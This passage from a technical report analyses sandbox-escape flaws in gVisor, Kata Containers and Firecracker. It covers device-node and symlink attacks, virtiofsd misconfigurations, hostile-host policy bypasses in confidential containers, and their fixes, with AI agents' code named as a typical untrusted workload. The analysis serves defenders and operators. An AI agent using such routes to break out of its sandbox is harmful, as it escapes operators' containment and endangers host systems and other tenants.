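In addition to the rename call, Horn found one such mistake in 2018. It was the race mentioned earlier, which let the Sentry's cache of file names stop matching the host. According to Cybersecurity Help's bulletin, an attacker could make two cache entries refer to the same host file, and then overwrite host files from inside a Docker container that used gVisor. The bulletin classifies the attacker as someone on the local network, which does not fit its description of an attack from inside a container.

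This flaw was more dangerous than the one involving the rename call because the attacker did not need to control the Sentry first. Proof-of-concept code is public, but Cybersecurity Help knew of no malware that used it. gVisor's developers fixed the flaw. Vumetric's *Google Project Zero-es in on Google project* (2018) described the result as an escape. Overwriting the right host file could well lead to running code on the host, but the bulletin reports only the overwriting, which gVisor's current rules would class as Exfil.

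The bulletin lists no CVE number for the race, and stack.watch's list does not include it. An operator who checked only CVEs for gVisor's early flaws would have found the rename call, which needed a compromised Sentry, but not the race, which worked from an ordinary container.

Of the nine listed CVEs, only CVE-2026-96812 is described as letting an attacker run code on the host. The stack.watch entry, dated 25 September 2026, gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attacker supplied a container image that included a device node, a special file that represents a kernel driver rather than stored data. When the sandboxed program opened the node, the Gofer opened the corresponding device on the host.

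The device belongs to CUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a device driver. The attacker could use it to register a new device on the host. udev, the host service that responds to new devices, has a helper that runs as root. Because CUSE placed too few limits on how a program acting as a driver could handle requests, the attacker could overwrite the helper's memory and run code as root.

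The Gofer's restricted view of the file system did not stop the attack, because a device node leads to the same driver wherever the node is stored. The Sentry's seccomp filter did not apply to the Gofer, which is a separate process. An ordinary container would usually have stopped this attack at the first step, because runc uses cgroups to limit which devices a container may open. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a breakout requires exploits against several layers at once. The project's reporting policy qualifies this with "usually", and CVE-2026-96812 is an exception.

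A platform was at risk only if its host had CUSE enabled and an attacker could deploy an image. The second condition excludes platforms that run only images their operator built, even if a program in one of those images becomes malicious. Many services that run code for customers or AI agents meet that condition because they accept customers' images.

gVisor's developers fixed the flaw in a commit whose identifier begins 573a9e73. The entry gives no release number, so operators have to check that their build includes that commit. It describes the attack without reporting that anyone used it against a victim, which makes the public evidence an advisory. Disabling CUSE on the host would remove the condition that the attack needs, though the entry does not list this as a workaround.

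The documentation for *package devutil*, a part of gVisor's code, includes a function that the Sentry uses to have the Gofer open a named file in the host's /dev directory. Some device access is therefore intended, and refusing to open any device would block it. The Gofer has to distinguish devices that the operator has allowed from nodes that came with an image.

### Settings that widen the path

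Operators can also open routes to the host themselves, the broadest being host networking. When it is on, the Sentry uses the host kernel's network stack instead of its own, and its system call filter has to let it create sockets. A bug in Linux's network code may then be enough for a program in the sandbox to become root on the host.

Horn found in 2018 that gVisor's host networking setting, besides giving the Sentry full capabilities, let a compromised Sentry connect to the control sockets of host services, including systemd, which starts and stops the other services on most Linux machines. The system call filter also allowed ioctl, a call that reaches many drivers and file systems, with any arguments. Horn expected few users to be affected, because gVisor's instructions already warned that host networking reduced isolation.

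A Unix socket is an address in the file system through which programs on one machine exchange data. *package fsgofer*, the documentation for the Gofer's file server, lists one option that lets the Gofer connect to such sockets on the host and another for named pipes, which serve a similar purpose. The danger depends on which program is listening. A logging service may accept only text, while Docker's control socket accepts commands to start containers outside gVisor.

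By default, gVisor puts an overlay only on the container's root file system. If the operator shares other directories and makes them writable, a hostile program can change their contents on the host. The operator can prevent this by applying the overlay to every mount.

gVisor also lets companies extend the Gofer to serve files from network storage or an encrypted file system. Each extension adds code to a process outside the sandbox and may add system calls to the Gofer's own permitted list. In the other direction, an operator can supply the container's files as a single read-only image in a format called EROFS, which the Sentry maps into its memory and reads without calls to the host's file system. If the sandbox has no other host mounts, it can run without a Gofer.

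### Whose flaw it is

gVisor's reporting policy does not give CVEs for break-ins that depend on these settings. In one of its examples, an attacker turns on host networking and then uses a Linux network bug to become root on the host. The policy classes this as an escape but attributes the bug to Linux, and treats the greater exposure as the intended effect of the setting. In another, an attacker configures the sandbox to include a host directory and reads the files in it, which is what the configuration asked for. The policy does cover hostile images, so CVE-2026-96812 falls just inside its limits.

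This position is reasonable. gVisor cannot detect whether an operator shared a directory deliberately, and no change to its code would make Docker's control socket safe to expose to a hostile program. gVisor uses the less secure networking mode only if the operator explicitly selects it. Services built on gVisor can add their own rules, and their providers are the ones who can fix those rules if they fail. For example, Google's managed Kubernetes service removes the raw-socket privilege from gVisor pods whose specification does not request it.

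The argument against it is that CVE scanners will not warn operators about a dangerous setting. The comparison with runc also sets a low standard, since people install gVisor because they want something stronger. Horn's findings weaken the case further. Linux supplied the network code, but gVisor's developers decided how many capabilities the Sentry had in host networking mode, so the consequences of a setting are not always due to another project's bug.

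The policy also makes it hard to compare gVisor with projects that use different criteria for CVEs. Kata's maintainers, for instance, accepted a CVE for a default that let pod authors change virtiofsd's options. *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes gVisor's security as "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines and cites gVisor's track record. Such a comparison will make gVisor look safer than it is unless it includes misconfigured deployments and flaws without CVEs, such as Horn's race.

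Google may not remain the only one to decide where the line falls. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, accepted gVisor on 28 September 2026, three days after the entry for CVE-2026-96812 appeared. Perot and Chen expect maintainers from outside Google to join within weeks. They also expect gVisor to adopt voting by organisation later, which would end Google's power to decide governance questions alone.

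## Weaknesses in the Kata agent and in how the host trusts the guest

Kata puts a virtual machine between the workload and the host, but the host still chooses which containers to run, supplies their files and collects their output. In 2020 a researcher exploited mistakes in this interaction between host and guest to get from a container to the host without defeating the processor's virtualization features.

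### What the agent does and what the host relies on

The agent starts as soon as the virtual machine has booted and waits for requests from the runtime over the virtual socket. According to *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), the two communicate through ttRPC, a protocol for calling functions in another program that suits systems with little memory. The same connection carries the standard input and output streams of the container's programs, according to Kata Containers' architecture documentation.

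One request sets up the sandbox and another creates a container in it. To create the container, the agent sets up namespaces and cgroups inside the guest, much as runc does on a host. When an operator runs an extra command in an existing container, the runtime forwards the command and the agent starts the process. Another request copies a file from the host into the guest.

The agent runs as root, so anyone who can send it requests controls the guest. Kata's developers publish a tool for sending it arbitrary requests and warn that careless use can kill a running sandbox. In an ordinary Kata installation, the host is supposed to control the guest, so this access is not a weakness. Kata's usual threat model also assumes that the software that runs the virtual machine is trustworthy, according to *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022).

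Avrahami identified three places where a hostile guest can attack the host: the runtime's handling of messages from the agent, the VMM itself, and the shared directory through which the runtime delivers the container's files. Both host and guest can change this directory, so after the runtime creates a folder there, the guest can replace it with a link to another location. Any host program that works in the directory must account for this possibility.

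### From the container to the guest

Avrahami, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in 2020. It starts from a malicious container, such as one run by a hostile customer of a cloud provider. Any privilege escalation bug in the guest's Linux kernel could have let the attacker out of the container, but Avrahami looked for a flaw in Kata itself.

The mistake was in how Kata adapted the container's configuration. Docker writes the configuration for the host, and Kata has to change it because the guest has different hardware. In doing so, Kata dropped several cgroups. Most cgroups only limit a container's resource use, which hardly matters when the container has a virtual machine to itself. But the device cgroup controls which devices a container may open. Without it, a container could open the guest's root disk, which stores the agent's program file.

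Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2020-2023, requires CAP_MKNOD, the privilege to create device nodes. Docker and Kubernetes with containerd gave containers this privilege by default, but Kubernetes with CRI-O, an alternative to containerd, did not. The container lacked the stronger privilege needed to mount the disk, but it could change the disk's contents directly. The changes had no immediate effect because the guest kernel keeps copies of running programs in memory. Avrahami found a way around this and ran code as root in the guest, outside the container.

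According to the GCVE (2020) entry, an attacker could then pose as the agent. The flaw affected QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor guests in their default configuration, but not guests that load their root file system into memory from an initrd, a small archive supplied at boot.

### From the guest to the host

Avrahami discovered the next flaw by accident. After he tested the first attack on Cloud Hypervisor, Kata stopped working. He found that the virtual machine's image file on the host contained the junk data that the test had written over the agent.

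CVE-2020-2025 arose because Kata started every virtual machine from the same image file and, with Cloud Hypervisor, saved the guest's changes back to that file. One hostile guest could therefore take control of every sandbox that started after it. By default, all the VMMs used the same image, so the damage could spread to guests on QEMU and Firecracker, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-15249* (2020) also notes. On a machine shared by several customers, this was a serious breach even before the attacker reached the host.

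The final step used the shared directory, where the runtime mounts a container's image before the container starts. The mount operation follows links, so a hostile guest could put a link where the runtime expected an ordinary folder and make it mount the attacker's image over a host directory the attacker chose. Programs on the host could then load the attacker's files instead of their own, so this flaw, CVE-2020-2026, could lead to code execution on the host.

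The attacker had to control the guest before the runtime created the container, but the attack began in a container that was already running. Avrahami therefore ran the malicious container twice. The first run changed the shared image, and the second started in a virtual machine that was compromised from boot. The demonstration ended with code running on the host, so it was a full escape from inside a container.

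CVE-2020-2024 is a related flaw outside this chain. When a container ends, the runtime unmounts its image from the shared directory, and the unmount also followed links. A hostile guest could redirect it to the host's root directory and detach every file system mounted below, including those for devices and processes. The host could then no longer run containers. Timing was not an obstacle here, because the runtime unmounts the image only after the container has run.

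| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | Where it applies | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-2023 | Container with CAP_MKNOD | Root in the guest | QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, default settings | 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 |
| CVE-2020-2025 | Guest | Control of later guests | Cloud Hypervisor, with other VMMs exposed through the shared image | 1.11.0 |
| CVE-2020-2026 | Guest compromised before the container is created | Code execution on the host | Kata's runtime, where host and guest share a directory | 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 |
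| CVE-2020-2024 | Guest | A disabled host | Kata's runtime, where host and guest share a directory | 2020 |

In laboratory tests, Avrahami demonstrated the first stage, the unmounting attack and the complete chain, all on a standard Docker setup with one container in each virtual machine. Cloud Native Now's *Palo Alto Networks Discloses Kata Container Flaws* (2020) reported that several cloud providers relied on Kata, but the tests do not establish that the chain would have worked against any of them. The chain required Cloud Hypervisor and the ability to start a second container from the altered image.

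Version 1.11.0 blocked the attack chain Avrahami had demonstrated, because guests could no longer change the image. But Intruder's *CVE-2020-2026* (2020) points out that a guest running several containers could also meet the timing condition. An attacker might have broken out of the first container in a Kubernetes pod before the runtime created another, without altering the image. Avrahami considered Kubernetes setups vulnerable but more complex to attack, and did not demonstrate this route.

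The four flaws arose because Kata's own code left out a restriction, saved changes it should have discarded and followed links it should have refused. None involved memory corruption or a failure of the processor's isolation. A count of VMM escapes would miss most of these flaws, and severity scores don't reflect them well either. Palo Alto Networks rated CVE-2020-2023 at 3.8 out of 10 (low), although it was the first step of a full escape.

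### What changed in Kata 2 and 3

Kata 2 replaced the original agent, which used code from runc, with a new one written in Rust. It also reduced the number of host processes that handle data from the guest. Kata 1 needed 2N+1 helper processes, called shims, for a pod with N containers, and sometimes a separate proxy to carry messages to the guest. In Kata 2, a single shim manages the whole pod and communicates with the agent directly.

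Kata 3 introduced a second runtime, also in Rust, and *Open Source for the AI Era* (Price, 2026) presents a new Rust-based runtime as one of the main features of Kata 4.0. Rust's memory safety would not have prevented Avrahami's attacks, because a Rust program can follow a link to the wrong place as easily as a program in any other language. In May 2026, *CVE-2026-47243* (Bombo, 2026) announced a link-based escape made possible by how the Rust runtime used virtiofsd.

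### Another writable guest disk

Six years after CVE-2020-2023, Kata's maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-24834, a flaw with almost the same effect. It let a container on Cloud Hypervisor alter the guest's root file system and run code as root in the guest. The attacker again needed CAP_MKNOD. Docker's *CVE-2026-24834* reproduces the project's advisory, which includes a working proof of concept.

The cause was that neither the guest kernel nor Cloud Hypervisor blocked writes to a disk that Kata's design treated as read-only. To avoid copying, Kata mapped the image file directly into the guest's memory, where it appeared as a persistent-memory disk. Linux's driver for this type of disk never marked it as read-only, so the guest kernel accepted writes. Cloud Hypervisor could not reject them because they were ordinary writes to memory rather than requests to an emulated device.

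Cloud Hypervisor, however, kept the changes from reaching the file on the host. It gave the guest a private copy of any memory the guest altered and discarded the copy when the virtual machine stopped, so the attacker could change the running guest but not the next one. This removes the middle step of Avrahami's chain, and the maintainers believed that the host and other virtual machines were safe.

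The maintainers made one exception, for 64-bit Arm processors, where QEMU could not make this type of memory read-only. They thought that a guest's changes might reach the image file, which would let an attacker affect later guests, as with CVE-2020-2025. The advisory does not include a demonstration.

Kata 3.27.0 fixed the flaw in February 2026. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026), Cloud Hypervisor guests now get their root file system from an ordinary virtual disk, which handles reads and writes as requests. The change described there does not cover QEMU on Arm, so operators of those machines should check whether their version of QEMU has added read-only support. It also does not change which devices a container may open. Avrahami advised operators in 2020 to remove CAP_MKNOD from containers that don't need it, which would also have blocked the 2026 attack.

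According to *4.4.0*, the notes for a later Kata Containers release, standard guest disks will use EROFS, the read-only format that gVisor also supports. The guest kernel cannot change files through an EROFS file system, but the format alone would not stop an attacker who could write to the underlying disk.

GitHub's advisory rates the severity of CVE-2026-24834 at 5.2 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rates it at 9.3. As with control of gVisor's Sentry, the loss depends on what else the pod holds, and the lower score seems to fit a pod with one hostile container better. In either case, an attacker with root in the guest can attack the VMM and the shared directory with fewer restrictions than a program in a container would have.

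### Images that contain no files

A hostile image can also trigger a fault in the runtime before any of the image's code runs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24054* (2026) describes a fault that occurred when an image was malformed or had no layers, the sets of files that make up an image. containerd had nothing to unpack, so it gave Kata an empty directory on the host as the container's root file system. Kata's runtime wrongly treated the directory as a disk, looked up the disk that stored it, and attached that disk to the guest.

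The disk belonged to the host, which was still using it. Two kernels could now allocate space in the same file system without tracking each other's changes. According to the entry, file system errors occurred on the host, and the host's disk might become read-only, which would stop most services from working.

The attacker here is anyone who can supply an image. vuln.today's Kata Containers list gives the flaw the maximum score of 10 and calls it a sandbox escape. The MITRE entry does not report code execution on the host, so it supports a narrower description, HostDoS in gVisor's terms. That description may understate the danger, because a guest with access to the host's disk could perhaps read the host's files or change them in ways that help the attacker more than damaging them would. A proof of concept exists, and version 3.26.0 fixed the flaw in January 2026.

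In this case, an unusual but simple input caused the runtime to select the wrong disk, without the guest misdirecting it as in the 2020 attacks. The platforms at risk were those that accept images from outsiders, as with gVisor's device-node flaw.

### When the host is the attacker

Confidential containers are meant to protect the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the host can't read it, but the host still starts the virtual machine, supplies its disks and sends requests to the agent. A request to run a command in a container is routine in ordinary Kata, but in a confidential container it could let a hostile cloud operator steal the customer's data.

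Checking the guest once, at the start, does not solve this, so the agent has to check every request for as long as the guest runs. *Parma* (2023), which proposes a design for confidential containers, describes a host that behaves correctly until the guest has proved its identity and received its secrets, then adds containers that let an attacker run code remotely.

In *Parma* the agent does this with a policy, a set of rules that the customer can verify. Before performing an action, the agent looks up the rule that allows or denies it. The policy can also keep records, so a rule may depend on what happened earlier. When the guest starts, the processor measures the policy by computing a fingerprint of it, so the customer's verification service can refuse to release secrets to a guest with a different policy.

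The paper argues by induction that this design is secure. The guest starts in a state that the verification service has checked, and every later change has to pass a rule that preserves the properties that made the starting state safe. The guest should therefore remain safe however many requests the host sends. The argument holds only if the starting check works, no request can avoid the rules, and the rules are correct. Kata uses a similar design, with policies in the same language, Rego, and researchers have found flaws in Kata that break each of these conditions.

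CVE-2025-58354 let a hostile host bypass the guest's check of its launch settings on machines with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58354*, Kata delivers the policy and other launch settings in a package called initdata, which the guest is supposed to verify before using. The host provides the storage from which the guest reads, so it could make selected read or write operations fail, and the guest would skip the verification instead of stopping.

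According to OSV's *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), the host could run any workload while presenting it to Trustee, the verification service, as harmless. This is more serious than tampering with one container, because a customer's service might give secrets to software the attacker chose. The public evidence is an advisory. Kata 3.21.0 fixed the flaw in September 2025.

CVE-2026-64676, the memory-management flaw mentioned earlier, arose because Kata's developers added two functions to the agent's interface without connecting them to the policy check. Even a policy that denied everything would not have blocked them. The host could use them to force the guest to move memory to disk, discard cached data or rearrange its memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) rules out code execution and disclosure of memory, and the feature is off by default. A host can already slow a guest by giving it less processor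 time, so the attacker gained little. The same mistake would have mattered far more in a function that copied files or started programs. Version 4.0.0 fixed the flaw in August 2026.

Two other flaws were in the policy rules. Customers can write their own policies or generate them with Kata's genpolicy tool. The host can use the agent's CopyFile request to put files in the guest, and a generated policy allowed this only within one shared directory. CopyFile can also create links, but the policy checked only the path of the new file or link, not where a link led. A hostile host could therefore write outside the permitted directory, including into the container's own image.

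This flaw, CVE-2026-41326, reverses the roles in CVE-2020-2026, where the guest planted a link that misled the host's runtime. Here the host planted a link that misled the guest's agent. The attacker could replace a program that the customer's workload would run and use it to send out the customer's data. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation* credits three people with finding the flaw independently and outlines a proof of concept. The flaw affects anyone who relies on genpolicy's standard rules to protect the image from the host. Customers with their own policies may also be vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) lists versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 as affected and 3.29.0 as fixed.

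Four months later, Huber (2026), in *CVE-2026-77176*, announced a similar gap on behalf of Kata's vulnerability team. Generated policies did not adequately check the storage and mounts that the host specified when asking the agent to create a container. A hostile host could mount files of its choice over sensitive locations, exposing confidential information or making the workload accept false input. Huber describes these as host locations, but the title of the original report refers to paths in the guest, which makes more sense because the attacker already controls the host.

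Huber's notice described the flaw without a demonstration and gave 4.1.0 as the version that would fix it. The fix changes genpolicy, so customers who generated policies with an older version probably need to regenerate them. Updating the host software would not change the rules in existing policies.

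## Escapes from Kata through the shared file system, virtio-fs

In the last step of Avrahami's 2020 attack, a hostile guest planted a link in the directory that Kata shares between host and guest, and Kata's runtime followed it. The runtime works in that directory mainly when containers start and stop, but virtiofsd, the host process that serves the directory, handles the guest's file requests for as long as the virtual machine runs. In May 2026 Kata's maintainers fixed a flaw that let root in the guest become root on the host through virtiofsd, and another that let a pod's author share the host's whole file system with the guest.

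### How the guest reaches host files

Virtio-fs builds on FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), a protocol Linux uses to pass file operations to an ordinary program instead of handling them in the kernel. The kernel and that program normally run on the same machine, but virtio-fs puts them on opposite sides of the virtual machine's boundary. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *virtiofs*, the guest acts as the client and the host as the server, and requests travel through a virtio queue.

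When a program in a Kata container opens a file, the guest kernel looks up the path one name at a time. For each name not in its cache, it queues a request containing a directory's identifier and the name to find there. Virtiofsd takes the request, makes the corresponding system call to the host kernel and writes the result into the part of the buffer reserved for the reply. Reading, writing, renaming and creating links work the same way, each with its own type of request. In a faster optional mode, QEMU maps parts of a file directly into the guest's memory, but virtiofsd still has to open the file first.

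In FUSE, the kernel is usually trusted and has to guard against a faulty or hostile file server. Virtio-fs reverses this, because an attacker may control the kernel that sends requests to the server. The developers called this a "security inversion" in a 2019 KVM Forum talk, *virtio-fs*.

Root in the guest can bypass the guest kernel's file system code and put any request in the queue. The host therefore cannot rely on the guest to check file permissions, send only single names rather than paths, or use its own drivers for device files instead of having the host open them, as an ordinary Linux guest does. The host is safe only if virtiofsd refuses every request that leads outside the shared directory, or cannot reach anything outside it.

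### Virtiofsd's own confinement

A container's files belong to many users, so virtiofsd has to create and open files as any user. It therefore runs as root, or as a "fake" root in a user namespace, where a process has root's powers over only a limited range of users. According to its manual, Docs.rs' *virtiofsd 1.14.0*, the capabilities virtiofsd keeps after it starts include changing a file's owner, ignoring file permissions and creating device files.

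Virtiofsd's sandbox limits which files it can reach with those powers. According to QEMU's manual, in the default mode, called namespace, virtiofsd makes the shared directory its root directory and moves into separate process and network namespaces. Absolute paths then start at the shared directory, so a symbolic link to one of the host's system directories leads to a directory of that name inside the share, or to nothing if there isn't one.

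Hajnoczi (2020), in *virtiofsd*, proposed a weaker mode, chroot, for when virtiofsd runs in an unprivileged container and cannot create namespaces. This mode also restricts paths to the shared directory, but it leaves the other mounts in place and relies on the seccomp filter to block calls that would change them. According to Docs.rs' *virtiofsd 1.12.0*, both modes prevent escapes through symbolic links. Operators can also turn the sandbox off, but the manual advises against it.

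The seccomp filter limits what an attacker could do after taking over virtiofsd. By default, the kernel kills the process if it makes a system call that the filter does not permit. The filter must permit the call that creates links, because virtiofsd needs it for legitimate guest requests. But the filter cannot read the path in a call, which contains only the path's memory address, so only the sandbox or a check in virtiofsd's own code can distinguish a link inside the shared directory from one outside it.

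### From root in the guest to root on the host

CVE-2026-47243 arose because Kata's Rust runtime started virtiofsd as root with both the sandbox and the seccomp filter off. A hostile guest could send virtiofsd a request to create a link, with a full host path as the link's name. Virtiofsd accepted the name and, with no sandbox to redirect the path into the shared directory, created the link at that path on the host. In the default mode, the same request should create a link only inside the shared directory.

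Creating a link can be dangerous even though it neither overwrites an existing file nor reveals its contents, because some host services automatically load whatever they find in certain directories and trust files there that belong to root. NVD's *CVE-2026-47243 Detail* explains that an attacker could use such a link to make the host's task scheduler run a guest-controlled file as root. This breaks the virtual machine's isolation completely, without any fault in the VMM, KVM or the processor.

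The advisory that Bombo announced includes a proof of concept that, when tested with QEMU, ran code as root on the host. The advisory also confirms the flaw with Cloud Hypervisor. In both cases, virtiofsd ran as a separate process on the host. The advisory reports no attacks outside these tests.

The attacker first needs root in the guest, or equivalent power. Root inside a Kata container is not normally enough, because the container's restrictions separate the program from the guest's devices. A hostile program would need another flaw, such as a privilege escalation bug in the guest's Linux kernel or CVE-2026-24834, the writable-disk flaw that Kata fixed in February 2026. An installation older than 3.27.0 that used Cloud Hypervisor and the Rust runtime may have had both Kata flaws. An attacker could combine them to get from a container to the host, though neither advisory describes that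 combination. No second flaw is needed if an operator gives containers full privileges in the guest on the assumption that the virtual machine will contain them.

GitHub scored the flaw 9.2 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. The score on the older version 3.1 is 8.7. Both scores already reflect that the attacker needs high privileges in the guest.

Kata 3.31.0 fixed the flaw. Bombo announced the flaw on 21 May 2026, but NVD did not publish its entry until 7 August, eleven weeks later, so operators who relied on NVD alone learned of a route to host root long after the fix was public. Another database entry for the flaw lists too many versions, going back to Kata 1.9.3, although Kata had no Rust runtime until version 3. A scanner that uses this list could flag installations that never had the flaw.

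The number of exposed installations was probably limited, because the Go runtime was still Kata's default in May. Vancsa (2026) announced in July, in *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*, that the Rust runtime had become the default. If the flaw had lasted until then, operators would have received it by default.

Bombo did not explain why the Rust runtime had turned both protections off. Hajnoczi's reason for a weaker sandbox was that an unprivileged container cannot create namespaces, but that reason does not obviously apply to a process running as root on the host.

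### Pod annotations as a way in

Kubernetes lets whoever creates a pod attach annotations, which are labelled pieces of text for other software to read. Kata treats some annotations as settings, so different pods can have different options. The operator's configuration file lists which of these settings a pod may change.

Before version 3.31.0, Kata's default settings allowed a pod annotation to set extra start-up options for virtiofsd, which caused CVE-2026-44210. According to GCVE (2026), a pod's creator could use these options to replace the shared directory with the host's root directory and turn off virtiofsd's sandbox. Another annotation allowed by default changed the guest kernel's start-up settings and could turn on the Kata agent's debug console, which gave the attacker the access needed to mount the host's files. From inside the virtual machine, the attacker could then read or change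 any file on the host, including the one that stores password hashes.

NVD's *CVE-2026-44210 Detail* identifies the attackers as users who can create pods. Hostile code already running in a pod cannot use the flaw unless it has credentials for creating new pods, because its own pod's virtiofsd has already started with its options set.

Unlike CVE-2026-44210, CVE-2026-47243 requires the attacker to first gain root in the guest, but not to control the configuration. A company that writes its own pod specifications and runs AI agents' code in the pods would therefore have been exposed only to CVE-2026-47243, if it used the affected runtime. A cloud provider that accepts customers' specifications could have been exposed to both.

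GitHub scored CVE-2026-44210 at 5.8, while NVD scored it at 9.9. They used different versions of the scale, and GitHub recorded severe harm to other systems but none to the vulnerable component itself. NVD's score is more realistic for a cluster that several customers share, because one customer could read or alter every other customer's files on the machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no attacks. Kata 3.31.0 fixed this flaw too, but the mistake was in the default configuration, so operators who keep their old configuration files when they upgrade should check which annotations those files allow.

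Kata 3.31.0 was still open to a related attack. *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes (both rust and go) (CVE-2026-50540)* (Solar Designer, 2026) describes an annotation that tells Kata which configuration file to load. That file determines which programs Kata runs as the VMM and as virtiofsd. A pod's author who could place a file anywhere on the host that the runtime could read could make Kata run a program of their choice as root. Having to place the file makes this attack harder than exploiting CVE-2026-44210, but it gives direct code execution on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.6 and lists 4.0.0 as the fixed version.

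Kata's team made CVE-2026-50540 public on 20 July, as planned, but the organisers of a widely read security mailing list forgot to pass on the details until late August. Two days after publication, a Red Hat employee pointed out that the advisory mentioned only the Rust runtime, and Kata's team confirmed that the Go runtime had the same flaw. Operators who cannot upgrade can set a rule in Kubernetes that rejects any pod with this annotation.

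### The same mistakes since 2020

Virtiofsd originally came with QEMU. An earlier virtiofsd flaw, CVE-2020-35517, let a privileged guest user create a device file in the shared directory and use it to read and write the host's devices (P J P, 2021, *CVE-2020-35517 QEMU*). The attacker could disable the host or possibly gain more privileges there. The flaw resembles gVisor's CVE-2026-96812, in which the Gofer opened a device node that came with an image. In both cases, confining the process to one directory does not prevent the attack.

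INCIBE's *CVE-2020-35517* (2021) lists QEMU 5.0.0 to 5.2.50 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2. QEMU's developers already had a patch when P J P announced the flaw. Walsh (2021) of Red Hat replied the same day, in *CVE-2020-35517 QEMU*, that virtiofsd should run without the privilege to create device files by default. Virtiofsd 1.14.0, a much later version, still keeps that privilege. Without it, guests could not create device files in the shared directory, which some container software needs to do.

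| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | Underlying mistake | What the attacker gains | How it was shown | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-35517 | Privileged user in the guest | Virtiofsd opened device files for the guest | Access to host devices | Advisory | QEMU patch, January 2021 |
| CVE-2026-44210 | Author of the pod specification | Kata accepted virtiofsd options from pods | Any file on the host | Proof of concept | Kata 3.31.0 |
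| CVE-2026-47243 | Root in the guest | Kata ran virtiofsd as root without its protections | Code execution as root on the host | Laboratory | Kata 3.31.0 |
| CVE-2026-50540 | Author of the pod specification who can place a file on the host | Kata accepted any configuration file from pods | Code execution as root on the host | Advisory | Kata 4.0.0 |

Links are a recurring problem because anyone who controls a directory in a path can change where the path leads. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-77179, in Docker Sandboxes, which runs AI coding agents in small virtual machines. Its virtio-fs server on macOS followed links when it reopened a deleted file, so a hostile guest could read or change host files with the rights of the account that ran the virtual machine. Docker fixed the flaw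 in version 0.42.0 in September 2026 and has reported no attacks.

The damage from such a mistake depends on the server's privileges. Kata's virtiofsd ran as root, so it could create a misplaced link in the host's system directories, and the link would belong to root. If virtiofsd had run under an unprivileged account, the host kernel would have blocked it from creating the link there, even with the sandbox off.

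Kata 3.31.0 fixed two flaws in which Kata allowed virtiofsd's safe defaults to be overridden. In one, the Rust runtime turned off the sandbox and the filter. In the other, the configuration file let pod authors turn off the sandbox. An operator who read only virtiofsd's manual would have concluded that both protections were on. Operators can be sure only by checking the options virtiofsd is running with on their machines.

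### Safer ways to supply files

The easiest improvement is to keep virtio-fs and leave virtiofsd's sandbox and filter on. Running virtiofsd as root only within a user namespace adds another barrier, since a request that got past the sandbox would have only an unprivileged user's rights over the host's files. The operator has to assign a range of user IDs to each such process. In the 2022 mailing-list discussion *virtiofsd*, a developer mentioned work on running virtiofsd without privileges or a user namespace, but said it could not then switch freely between users and groups. That would be a problem for container images whose files belong to several users.

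In the same discussion, the developer thought virtiofsd should perhaps use openat2 by default where the kernel supports it, but nobody had written the code. This newer Linux system call can confine a single path lookup to a chosen directory. It would help most when the sandbox is off or has a gap. Because openat2 only opens files, virtiofsd would still need a separate check on the names of new links, which was the point of failure in CVE-2026-47243.

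A virtual disk (block device) avoids the problem because it doesn't need virtiofsd. Firecracker uses virtual disks and has no shared file system. In Kata, using them for the container's files is optional, and the operator also has to make sure that no other volume uses virtio-fs.

Disks are less convenient than a shared directory. The host has to put the container's files on a disk before the container starts. Two kernels cannot safely write to one ordinary disk file system, so a person cannot edit a project on the host while a program in the sandbox changes the same files. If Kubernetes updates a password or a settings file while the pod is running, something has to copy the new version into the guest.

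The host is also at risk if it collects results by mounting a disk that a hostile guest has written to. The guest may have deliberately corrupted the file system to exploit a bug in the host kernel code that reads it. Exporting the results through a program inside another sandbox is safer but takes more work.

Kata's own code has also mishandled disks. In CVE-2026-24054, the runtime attached a disk that the host was still using, and in CVE-2026-24834, the guest could write to a disk that was meant to be read-only. These errors were serious, but the host still has much less to check with a disk than with a file server.

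Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing* reports that Kata 4.0 manages block storage better under Kubernetes. Choosing Firecracker as the VMM would rule out virtio-fs, but Vancsa's overview lists only QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Dragonball for the new default runtime. The overview is not exhaustive, so operators who rely on Firecracker should check that the Rust runtime supports it before they switch.

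Copying files is a reasonable compromise for some workloads. Docker recommends that users who cannot update immediately work from a clone of their project and avoid adding writable host directories, though The Hacker News notes that this works only for Git projects. A service that runs short pieces of untrusted code and collects a small result loses little by using a disk or a copy. A coding agent that works on a large project alongside a person gains more from a shared directory, but the operator should share only that project and give virtiofsd as few privileges as possible.

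## Flaws in Firecracker's emulated devices and its jailer

Firecracker shares no directory with the guest, so a hostile guest has to attack the emulated devices or the host kernel. CVELogic's *amazon firecracker CVE Vulnerabilities (5)* listed five Firecracker CVEs as of mid-June 2026, and no sixth in Firecracker's own code appears to have been published by early December. Two are memory errors that a guest could trigger, two cause denial of service, and one is in the jailer. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an escape with any of them.

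### The devices

At launch, AWS described only three devices: a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Firecracker's website now advertises five. According to the hosting company Northflank, the other two are a virtual socket and a serial console. The virtual socket lets a program in the guest exchange data with the host without a network address. The serial console carries text such as boot messages and crash reports.

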